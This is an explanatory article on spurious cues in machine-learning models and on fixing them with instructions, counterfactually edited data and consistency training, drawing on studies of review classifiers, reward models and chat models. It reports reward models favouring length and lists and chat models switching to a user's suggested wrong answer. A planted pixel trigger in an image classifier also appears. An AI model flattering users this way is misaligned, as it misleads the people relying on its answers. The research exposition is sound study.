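# Verbal instructions versus counterexample data for stopping models from relying on unwanted cues

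## What is an unwanted cue, and why does ordinary training leave it in a model?

An unwanted cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but does not make that answer right. Researchers also call it a spurious cue or a shortcut. Language models pick up many such cues. A model may learn that longer replies earn higher ratings, or that a user's guess is usually correct, and then act on the pattern where it no longer holds. Developers can try to remove a cue by telling the model what to ignore or by writing down principles for its behaviour. They can also penalise explanations that point to the cue, or train on examples in which the cue does not predict the right answer. These methods differ in how well the fix holds on new kinds of data and in how easily a model can satisfy the training while still using the cue.

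### Confounding and selection

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that reads doctors' notes and predicts a diagnosis. Suppose the training notes come from several hospitals, one of which sees the condition more often than the rest, and its doctors open every note with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the diagnosis, so the classifier gives it weight, and accuracy falls at hospitals that supplied no training notes.

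The hospital is a confounder because it influences both the style of the notes and the frequency of the diagnosis, which makes the two correlated even though neither affects the other. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define a spurious association as one that comes from confounding and not from any direct or indirect causal path. A rough test is to imagine changing the feature and ask whether the label would still apply. For example, if someone deleted the boilerplate from a patient's notes, the patient would still have the disease.

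A cue can also enter through selection, when the label and the cue together determine which examples are included in the dataset. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating within the sample. They argue that each analyst has to judge whether a model may use genre for the task at hand. Statistics computed from the training set are not enough to decide this.

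### Eight restaurant reviews

Here is a made-up training set of eight reviews, followed by two new ones. The positive reviews come from a magazine whose critics visit good restaurants and always describe the room. The negative ones come from a complaints page.

| | Review | Right answer | Answer from "look for ambiance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Superb pasta and a warm ambiance. | positive | positive |
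| Training | The ambiance suited the excellent fish. | positive | positive |
| Training | Great service, quiet ambiance. | positive | positive |
| Training | Loved the curry, and the ambiance too. | positive | positive |
| Training | Cold soup and a rude waiter. | negative | negative |
| Training | The steak was burnt. | negative | negative |
| Training | We waited an hour for stale bread. | negative | negative |
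| Training | Overpriced and bland. | negative | negative |
| New | The ambiance was dismal and the fish was off. | negative | positive |
| New | The best dumplings in town. | positive | negative |

A model could get all eight training labels right by judging the sentiment or by looking for the word "ambiance". Training compares predictions with labels, and the two rules make the same predictions on these reviews, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Testing on held-out reviews does not help if they come from the same magazine and the same complaints page. The rules give different answers only on reviews like the last two. In a new batch where all four combinations of sentiment and ambiance are equally common, the ambiance rule would be right half the time. In a batch with the pattern reversed, it would always be wrong. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used this reversed test in *Inoculation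 Prompting* on models they had trained on real restaurant reviews that had this flaw.

The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training process as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper reports cases from medical imaging, language processing and health records in which such models behaved very differently when the domain changed.

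Real reviews show the effect too. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the sentiment flipped and little else changed. Linear classifiers trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on other originals but 51% on the edited versions, about the same as guessing. The classifiers had given high weight to words such as "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which the editors had no reason to change. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text, fell only from 87% to 82%. The researchers suggest that its pretraining included text in which these patterns did not hold. So a pretrained model starts with some preference between the rules, though not necessarily for the right one.

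### Why the easier feature tends to win

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a neural network often learns the easiest one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that on purpose-built datasets, networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when more complex features predicted the label just as well or better. Finding one word in a review is simpler than working out the reviewer's opinion, which may be expressed through negation or sarcasm.

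Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which a core feature matched the label 90% of the time, while a shortcut matched it no more often but was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, networks favoured it even if it was the worse predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. With coloured shapes, an image classifier likewise favoured the larger shape over a smaller one whose colour better predicted the label.

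For a simple linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the trade-off into one inequality. Let α be the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, β_s the strength of the cue in the input, and β_c the strength of the feature that matters. Simplicity bias sets in when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

In the eight reviews, α is 1, so the cue wins whenever it is the stronger signal. If one review in ten broke the pattern, 2α − 1 would be 0.8, and the cue would have to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the other signal to win.

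Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, warn that a bigger dataset does not by itself remove a spurious correlation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe conditions under which it can. They model an ideal learner that picks the rule p that minimizes L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's predictions are imperfect.

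Suppose that the ambiance rule takes 20 bits to describe, and that the sentiment rule takes 500 and is never wrong. If the ambiance rule is also never wrong in training, it gives the shorter total description however many reviews there are. If it is right 90% of the time, each label takes about 0.47 extra bits to encode, and the sentiment rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 1,000 reviews. At 99%, the switch takes about 5,900 reviews. A larger dataset therefore helps only if it contains exceptions to the ambiance rule. Unfortunately, the theory also implies that with enough data a learner can use complicated cues as well as simple ones. Marty and colleagues found that real networks followed the predicted sequence on images of coloured digits, a much simpler setting than language.

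### Cues in language models

Some of the best-known cues enter through preference data, in which people choose the better of two replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that longer replies are over-represented among the chosen ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons and found that when only one reply used a structured format, such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models learn from such choices to score replies, so they can come to give higher scores for length and formatting, and chatbots trained on those scores can learn to produce more of both.

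Others come from the way developers assemble training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular datasets. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. About 250 other examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. It then also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. As in the restaurant example, but with a different cue, the training data showed the behaviour without showing when it should stop.

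A user's stated opinion is a different kind of cue because models can learn to follow it without flawed fine-tuning data. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that hints such as "I think the answer is B" draw models away from correct answers through a few internal components that already exist after pretraining. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples was enough to activate those components in chat format. None of the examples contained a cue, so cleaning the data would not have prevented this.

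Demographic details can also change a model's answers. In the clinical tests in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic prefix to a question changed the model's answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), although the clinical facts stayed the same. The prefixes were deliberately artificial, so the figure measures sensitivity under stress and is weak evidence of how often this happens to patients.

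### Counterfactual invariance, and when it is the wrong goal

Veitch and colleagues gave a precise form to the idea that a cue should make no difference. Wang and colleagues apply it to reward models. Let T be a prompt together with a reply, z a value of the cue (a reply length, say), and T(z) the version of the text that would have existed had the cue taken that value and everything else stayed the same. A reward model r is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if

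r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

A model that does not rely on a cue gives the same output when only that cue changes. For example, a sentiment model should give "Superb pasta and a warm ambiance" and "Superb pasta and a warm welcome" the same label. A model that looks for the word "ambiance" instead of judging the sentiment would label them differently.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check the equation on them directly. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker conditions that can be checked on observed data. When the label shapes the text, as a diner's opinion shapes a review, an invariant model's outputs must be independent of the cue among examples with the same label. The eight reviews can't be used for this check because they include no positive review without ambiance and no negative review with it.

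Invariance is also too strict a goal for many cues. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as the director's name in a sentence that praises a film, from features that a model needs but cannot rely on alone. For example, the word "not" does not make a review negative on its own, but a model that ignored it would misread "not good". The paper found that removing needed features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance.

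Personal details raise the same difficulty. A patient's sex should not alter advice about a sprained wrist, but it can matter to advice about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender into three classes: those that should get the same response, those whose responses must use the detail, and those where either is acceptable. They acknowledge that these labels rest on contestable value judgements. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) likewise scores models on whether they treat groups differently when the question calls for it. Other cues can also be useful, since a user's opinion can be right and some questions need a long reply. For such cues, the better target is a *selective fix*, which stops the model from following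 a cue when it misleads but lets the model use it when it is informative.

### Four ways to supply what the data lack

To rule out the ambiance rule, someone has to add information that the eight reviews do not contain. A developer can write an instruction ("a mention of ambiance is not a reason for a positive rating") or a correction that states what the model got wrong and when the correction applies. A constitution, or model spec, is a more general document on how the model should behave. It might include the principle that every rating should be based on the writer's opinion, perhaps with a reason. An explanation constraint adds a penalty during training whenever the model's explanation for a rating points to "ambiance", a word that a person has marked as irrelevant. Counterexample data would add the two new reviews to the training set with their correct labels, so the ambiance rule would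 be right on eight reviews out of ten instead of eight out of eight.

### How to tell whether a fix worked

The most direct measure is *cue following*, or how often adding or changing a cue moves the model's answer to the one the cue favours. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measure it separately for misleading and correct cues. For misleading cues, they take the questions the model answers correctly without a cue and calculate the share on which it switches to the wrong option named by the cue. For correct cues, they take the questions the model gets wrong without a cue and calculate the share on which it switches to the right option named by the cue.

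Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own. Misleading cues make it switch to a wrong answer on 24 of those 60, a rate of 0.40, and correct cues make it switch to the right answer on 20 of the other 40, a rate of 0.50. If training lowers the first rate to 0.10 and the second only to 0.45, the fix is selective. If both rates fall to 0.10, the model now mostly ignores cues, whether they are right or wrong. A test that uses only misleading cues would give both outcomes the same score. Gupta and colleagues count a fix as selective when following of misleading cues drops by at least 0.05 and following of correct cues drops by at most half as much.

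*Worst-group accuracy* suits tasks such as review classification, where the cue is part of the text. Researchers divide the test set into groups by label and cue, compute accuracy within each, and report the lowest figure. If 950 of 1,000 reviews fit the ambiance pattern and 50 break it, the ambiance rule scores 95% overall and 0% in its worst group.

Both measures depend on which data the tester uses. *Out of distribution* describes test data that differ in kind from the training data, and in work on cues it has at least three meanings:

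- New questions, with the same cue in the same form. Gupta and colleagues drew their test items from 465 questions that were absent from training.
- A new wording or position for the same cue. They tried six phrasings at four places in the prompt, from before the question to after the final instruction.
- A new cue altogether. Their models trained on a user's suggested answer and then faced five other kinds of cue, among them a planted earlier answer and a distracting fact.

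A model that ignores an unwanted cue on new questions may still follow that cue in a new position, or follow a different cue. For example, it could learn to disregard "I think the answer is B" at the top of any prompt and still follow the same sentence at the bottom.

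## When do counterexamples teach a model to drop a cue?

Even with the two new reviews added to the restaurant data, the word "ambiance" would still predict the label well. In the inequality for a simple linear model, α would be 0.8, and the model would use the cue instead of the sentiment signal whenever the cue was more than about 1.7 times as strong. To make the word useless as a predictor, a developer needs as many reviews that break the pattern as reviews that fit it. Counterfactual augmentation produces the pattern-breaking reviews by adding a minimally edited copy of each training example.

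### Flipping the label or changing the cue

An editor can change the part of the text that decides the label, or change the cue and leave the label alone.

| Edit | Review | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Superb pasta and a warm ambiance. | positive |
| Flip the label | Soggy pasta and a chilly ambiance. | negative |
| Change only the cue | Superb pasta and a warm welcome. | positive |

Suppose an editor rewrites all eight reviews so that their labels flip, and keeps the originals. Eight of the sixteen reviews mention ambiance, four of them positive and four negative, so the ambiance rule is right half the time. In the inequality, α is 0.5 and the cue's side is zero. The same holds for any other feature the editor left unchanged. If the magazine's critics also favoured long sentences, long sentences would stop predicting praise, even if nobody had noticed the habit.

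Changing only the cue in all eight reviews balances the word "ambiance" just as well, but long sentences would still be correlated with praise. The editor also has to know what the cue is, but the job is easier to automate because nobody has to work out which words carry the opinion. According to Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, edits that keep the label stop a model from reacting to changes that don't matter, while edits that flip the label stop it from overlooking changes that do. Consistency training, covered in the next section, also uses pairs that differ only in the cue.

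### Human editors and film reviews

In their film-review experiment, Kaushik and colleagues used edits that flip the label. They sampled 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two crowd workers. The workers had to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the film's rating from three stars to eight. Others put sarcastic quotation marks around words of praise. The researchers rejected about 2% of the edits and kept one edited version of each review, which left 1,707 pairs for training.

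The table gives the accuracy (%) of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
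| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Training only on edited reviews reverses the problem. A horror review edited to be positive still contains the word "horror", so the linear classifier learns to associate the word with praise and does badly on the originals. When the classifier is trained on both sets, "horror" appears equally often with each label and loses its weight. Adding more original reviews helps much less than adding edited ones. The linear classifier scored 60.9% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 originals, but 87.3% after training on 1,700 originals plus their edits. Including the edits lowered accuracy on original reviews by one to two points compared with training on the same number of reviews, all originals.

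A model trained on edited reviews has an advantage on edited test reviews, so results on other sources are more informative. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on a mix of original and edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Four other types of classifier improved in nearly every case. A learned link between horror and negative reviews is of little use for classifying product reviews, while words like "awful" have much the same meaning across sources.

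Kaushik and colleagues repeated the procedure on natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard dataset, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label, a well-known flaw. A classifier given only the hypotheses got 69% right, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Editors therefore kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise to fit each of the other two labels, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three. Because these edits removed the shortcut from the data, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the edited pairs scored 32.4% on the original test set, slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

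A BERT model that saw both sentences reached 54.3% accuracy on pairs with edited premises when trained on 500,000 original pairs, and 64.6% when trained on a mixture of 8,300 original and edited pairs. On the original test set, however, the model trained on the mixture scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for one trained on 8,300 original pairs.

A model might also learn to recognise edited text and treat it as a separate case, which would let it fit the training data while still relying on the cue elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited text from original text. BERT was 77.3% accurate on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, so a model could often recognise the edited reviews. On the inference pairs, BERT did little better than always answering "edited". The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are evidence that the models learned more than how to spot edits, since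 none of that text came from the editors.

### Why breaking the link works

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a small mathematical model of the effect. A hidden source z (the magazine or the complaints page) influences both a relevant feature x₁ (the opinion in the text) and an irrelevant one x₂ (mentions of ambiance). Only x₁ affects the label y:

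x₁ = bz + noise, x₂ = cz + noise, y = ax₁ + noise.

If x₁ is measured without error, a linear regression gives x₂ no weight. Measurement error in x₁ makes x₂ useful, because x₂ carries some information about z and therefore about the true value of x₁. If a, b, c and all the noise variances are 1, and the measurement error has variance e, the formulas give x₁ a weight of 3/(3 + 2e) and x₂ a weight of e/(3 + 2e). The weights are 1 and 0 when e = 0, 0.6 and 0.2 when e = 1, and 1/3 each when e = 3.

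The words of a review are recorded without error, but the researchers argue that a network's imperfect grasp of meaning has an effect similar to measurement error. A model that reads sarcasm badly has a noisy measure of opinion (x₁), so it can improve its guesses by looking at the genre (x₂). An editor who rewrites a review to flip its label sets x₁ directly, regardless of z. The irrelevant feature x₂ then has no connection with the label y, and its weight is zero however badly the model measures x₁.

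If that account is right, putting random words in place of the training passages that editors changed should push a model towards cues and hurt it most on new kinds of data. Putting random words everywhere else should damage the cues, and might even help on new data. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the original film reviews. When they replaced the passages that editors had marked as relevant, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the rest, it lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp.

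BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Noise in the relevant passages lowered its score on Yelp by 31.4 points, and noise elsewhere, which damaged the cues, still lowered it by 13.6. When the researchers used attention weights or gradients instead of people to choose the relevant words, the pattern did not appear, which suggests that the human editors had identified something these automatic scores did not capture. The researchers describe the mapping from their equations to real text as speculative and point out that a cue can also hold in a new domain. Genre, for example, might well predict sentiment in audiobook reviews.

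### When nobody has edited the data

A developer without edited pairs can add a term to the training loss that penalizes the model's outputs for varying with the cue. Veitch and colleagues proved that the form of this term has to depend on how the data arose.

For restaurant reviews, where the label shapes the text, the penalty should compare reviews with the same label. Suppose 80% of 500 positive reviews mention ambiance, and 20% of 500 negative ones do. A perfect classifier that ignores the word will still predict "positive" for 80% of the reviews that mention ambiance and 20% of those that don't, because those are the true proportions of positive reviews. A penalty on the difference between these two rates would apply even to this perfect classifier. Among positive reviews alone, the classifier predicts "positive" every time, whether or not the review mentions ambiance, so it incurs no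 penalty.

In other data, the text influences the label. For example, readers might vote on whether film reviews are helpful, with visitors to the horror board voting more generously. A good model scores how informative a review is, so if informative reviews are equally common on every board, its average score will be the same for horror reviews as for others. A penalty that compares average scores across all reviews is therefore correct. Generous voters also mark weaker reviews as helpful, so horror reviews with that label are less informative on average. A penalty that compared only reviews with the same label would push the model to score them too highly.

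Veitch and colleagues add that the comparison within each label is right even when the text shapes the label, provided that the link between cue and label comes only from selection and the cue itself has no influence on the label. The wrong penalty can therefore train a model away from the intended behaviour. Edited pairs avoid the choice of penalty. In the linear model of Kaushik and colleagues, flipping the label by hand breaks the label's link to the irrelevant feature whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

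### The objection from incomplete edits

All of this assumes that editors change every relevant feature, but Joshi and He argue that they don't, and that the omissions can do harm. In their example, an inference pair describes two children eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The number of children is equally relevant, since "three children" would also be a contradiction, but it stays the same while the label flips. The word "two" then appears equally often with each label, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. The mechanism that removes unwanted cues therefore also removes any relevant feature that the editors left unchanged.

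Joshi and He analysed this in a linear model with a cue and two groups of relevant features. The editors change only one of the groups, and the cue is as strong as both groups combined. They measured each trained model's error against an ideal model that ignores the cue, on test data where the cue is random. Their equations imply that the model trained with edits has twice the error of one trained on ordinary data if the edited features carry a fifth of the relevant signal, but a third of the error if they carry four fifths.

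Real edits showed the same weakness. Joshi and He sorted the inference edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues into types, such as inserting words, swapping single words, changing a number and adding or removing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 1,400 examples with edits of one type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% for one trained on ordinary data. But it did worse than that model on single-word swaps (67.8% against 75.2%) and negations (55.0% against 69.3%). Training on more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on a different inference dataset.

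Their most damaging result is that, on that other inference dataset, training with edits beat training on the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, presumably because each new batch of ordinary sentences brings in new relevant features while editors keep making the same kinds of change. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, adding more edited examples worsened performance on new data. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% when trained with the full set of inference edits and 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary data.

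Edits can also strengthen a cue. The easiest way to turn a sentence into a contradiction is to add "not", and models trained on the original dataset already tended to associate negation with contradiction. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation in the edited data. Accuracy on test pairs where a negation appears but the answer is not contradiction was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% without. Word overlap is another known cue, and the share of entailments among pairs with many words in common also rose in the edited data.

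These results are hard to reconcile with the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. The difference may be partly because a film review offers an editor more choices than a single sentence does. A ten-word sentence has few places to make a change, and "not" fits into most of them. When two workers edited the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews, so the film edits were probably more varied.

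### Aiming at a known cue

Joshi and He's objection applies to edits that flip the label, where the editor chooses which relevant features to change. A developer who already knows which cue is causing trouble can avoid this problem by changing only that cue, which leaves the relevant features and the label unchanged. Bharadwaj and colleagues, including Joshi, make this argument in their work on reward models. They accept that generic edits can fail for lack of variety, and they target five specific cues: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user).

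GPT-4o rewrote replies so that each test pair differed mainly in one cue, and three people judged each pair. Two figures measure the problem for each cue. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the reply with more of the cue. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model disagrees with most of the human judges. For example, the four reward models preferred the longer reply 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

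To create counterexamples, the researchers took pairs from ordinary preference data in which neither reply showed the cue, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to include it. For length, this meant making the poor reply longer while still labeling the original good reply as preferred. They tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue, and added some ordinary comparisons for lists and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

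The averages hide large differences between the cues. Changes are in percentage points.

| Cue | Synthesized pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

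Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from no change. For lists and sycophancy, agreement with people got slightly worse, if it changed at all. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before tuning, the reward models' preference for lists roughly matched people's, and their preference for sycophantic answers was somewhat weaker than people's, so reducing either one moved the models away from human judgement.

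The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. The reply with the cue loses in every synthesized pair, so a reward model can fit the data by treating the cue as a fault rather than as irrelevant. This does little harm when the cue is vagueness, which people seldom want, but it is a poor fit for lists, which readers often prefer for good reason. For the model to learn to ignore the cue, the cue would have to appear in winning replies as often as in losing ones, as "ambiance" does in the sixteen edited restaurant reviews. For the model to favor lists only where they help, the examples would also have to show when a list helps and when it does not.

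Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the tuned models with the same models before tuning, so extra training of any kind could account for some of the change. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Stable but Wrong*, a study of image classification. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and during part of the training they put a faint four-by-four-pixel square in the corner of every car photograph. When they later added this marker to test photographs of other things, it changed the network's answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never trained with the marker.

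The network then received 50 more images. About half were photographs of other objects with the marker added and their true labels kept, and the rest were cars without the marker. A control group of networks received the same 50 photographs and labels, but with no markers. Both groups were also retrained on a sample of earlier training images. The share of answers that changed depending on whether the marker was present fell by 0.234 with the counterexamples, from 0.335 to about 0.101, compared with 0.087 in the control group. The drop was larger with the counterexamples in all five training runs. Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5% after the counterexamples.

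Since the photographs and labels were identical, the extra reduction of 0.146 must come from the markers. With more counterexamples, the advantage over the control grew from 0.050 at 10 images to 0.199 at 200, while the control group did no better with 200 images than with 10. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulated search for good materials, where a model had wrongly ranked one region of the search space above another. Five measurements in the neglected region corrected the ranking in all 19 runs, while ten extra measurements at random locations corrected it in none.

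After 50 counterexamples, the network still relied on the marker about eight times as much as a network that had never learned it. The researchers had also planted the marker themselves, so they knew exactly what to put in the counterexamples. Few developers know this about the cues they want to remove. The marker was also the same small square every time, whereas vagueness or flattery can take many forms.

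### Counterexamples written or drawn by models

In the film-review study, each human edit took about five minutes, and the two datasets together cost $10,778. Early attempts to automate the editing did poorly. In their second paper, Kaushik and colleagues tried four systems designed to rewrite positive texts as negative ones and vice versa. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% after training on human edits and 80.0% after training on the same amount of unedited data. Training on the automatic edits gave lower scores than either, between 61.8% and 78.4%.

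Large language models write far more convincing edits, and GPT-4o produced all of the synthesized pairs for the reward models. In each of those training pairs, however, GPT-4o had edited only the losing reply, which gave the reward models another way to fit the data without giving up the cue. They could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues controlled for this in the test pairs by rewriting each reply to add the cue and then rewriting the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewritten text. A model that had only learned to penalize rewritten text would have shown little change in skew.

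A rewrite can also change the wording of a cue without removing it. Suppose a developer asks a language model to remove "ambiance" from the restaurant reviews, and it writes "atmosphere" instead. If the classifier relies on any mention of how the room feels, the edited review still contains the cue and fits the old pattern, so training on it strengthens the reliance the developer wanted to remove. A search for the word "ambiance" would miss this problem.

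*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. A language model proposes cues and writes each one as a short piece of code, such as a test for any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. It is told that the obvious fix, swapping in a near-synonym, does not count. The code checks whether the cue is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the label is still correct. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its earlier attempts.

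A human reviewer examined 100 edits that had passed both checks. The cue was gone in 98 of them and the label was intact in 94. Five of the doubtful cases were inference pairs in which the edit had narrowed or softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Edits that stay very close to the original meaning tend to keep the cue, while edits that move further from it may change the label. A sentence containing "never" may have no exact equivalent without a negation.

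Ravuru and Srivastava used these edits to find out which cues a classifier relied on. Of the ten cues they tested on inference data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. They kept the edits out of training, citing Joshi and He's finding that edited data can introduce patterns of its own. Instead, they used the code to group existing training examples by cue and label, and then balanced the groups. This works only if the data already contain counterexamples. In a set of online comments, where mentions of race or religion had become a cue for toxicity, retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The same method did not improve results on inference data.

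Balancing groups and editing a known cue both require a person or program to identify the cue first. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a method that works without this step. An image generator gradually alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, which reveals what the classifier was relying on. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that matters has changed. For example, a classifier meant to detect blond hair may learn to use the person's sex instead, because the training set contains few blond men. When the generator alters a photograph of a blond woman to get the answer "non-blond", it sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the picture is added to the training set with its original label.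 The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle repeats.

The method produces counterexamples to the rule the classifier currently uses, so it can target a second cue once the first has weakened. Bender and colleagues report that it outperformed both reweighting and explanation-based methods across five image datasets, with the largest gains where data were scarce and the cue was strong. The teacher can be a person with no training in machine learning, or another model that has learned from data without the cue, but it must be able to label generated images correctly. Counterexamples to the rule a model has learned can also come from turning a person's corrections to the model's explanations into new training examples, as a later section discusses.

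## Does training for the same answer with and without a cue teach a model when the cue matters?

Removing a cue from a film review requires careful editing, but in a chat prompt the cue is often a separate sentence, such as "I believe the answer is B", that a program can add or delete. *Consistency training* uses the resulting pairs of prompts to train a model to respond to the cued prompt as it would to the uncued one. The pairs are counterexample data, but no person supplies the correct label. The target is the model's own behaviour on the uncued prompt, which can be wrong.

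### Four things to match

Gupta and colleagues compared four methods, each of which matches a different part of what the model does:

- *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) matches output tokens. The model answers the uncued prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give that answer to the cued prompt.
- *Activation consistency training* (ACT) matches activations, the internal values a network computes for each token. It pulls the values for the cued prompt towards those for the uncued one, on the tokens that come after the cue.
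- *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each part of the question as it processes the text.
- *Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) matches answer rates. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, and reinforcement learning pushes it to give the cued letter equally often in both cases.

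In RMCT, the reward for an answer to a cued prompt is −(p − p₀)(y − p), where p and p₀ are the shares of answers that give the cued letter with and without the cue, and y is 1 if this answer gives that letter and 0 if not. If the cue raises the share from 0.2 to 0.6, an answer with the cued letter gets a reward of −0.16 and any other answer gets 0.24. Once the two shares are equal, every answer gets zero.

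The researchers trained two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt began with a user's suggested answer, which was right for 239 of the questions. The models replied with a single letter, without reasoning. The tests used this cue and five others: a planted earlier answer, a distracting fact, a distracting argument, worked examples that include the test question with a wrong answer, and worked examples in which a small square marks the chosen option.

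The table shows how often (%) a misleading cue drew a model away from an answer it had got right without the cue.

| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

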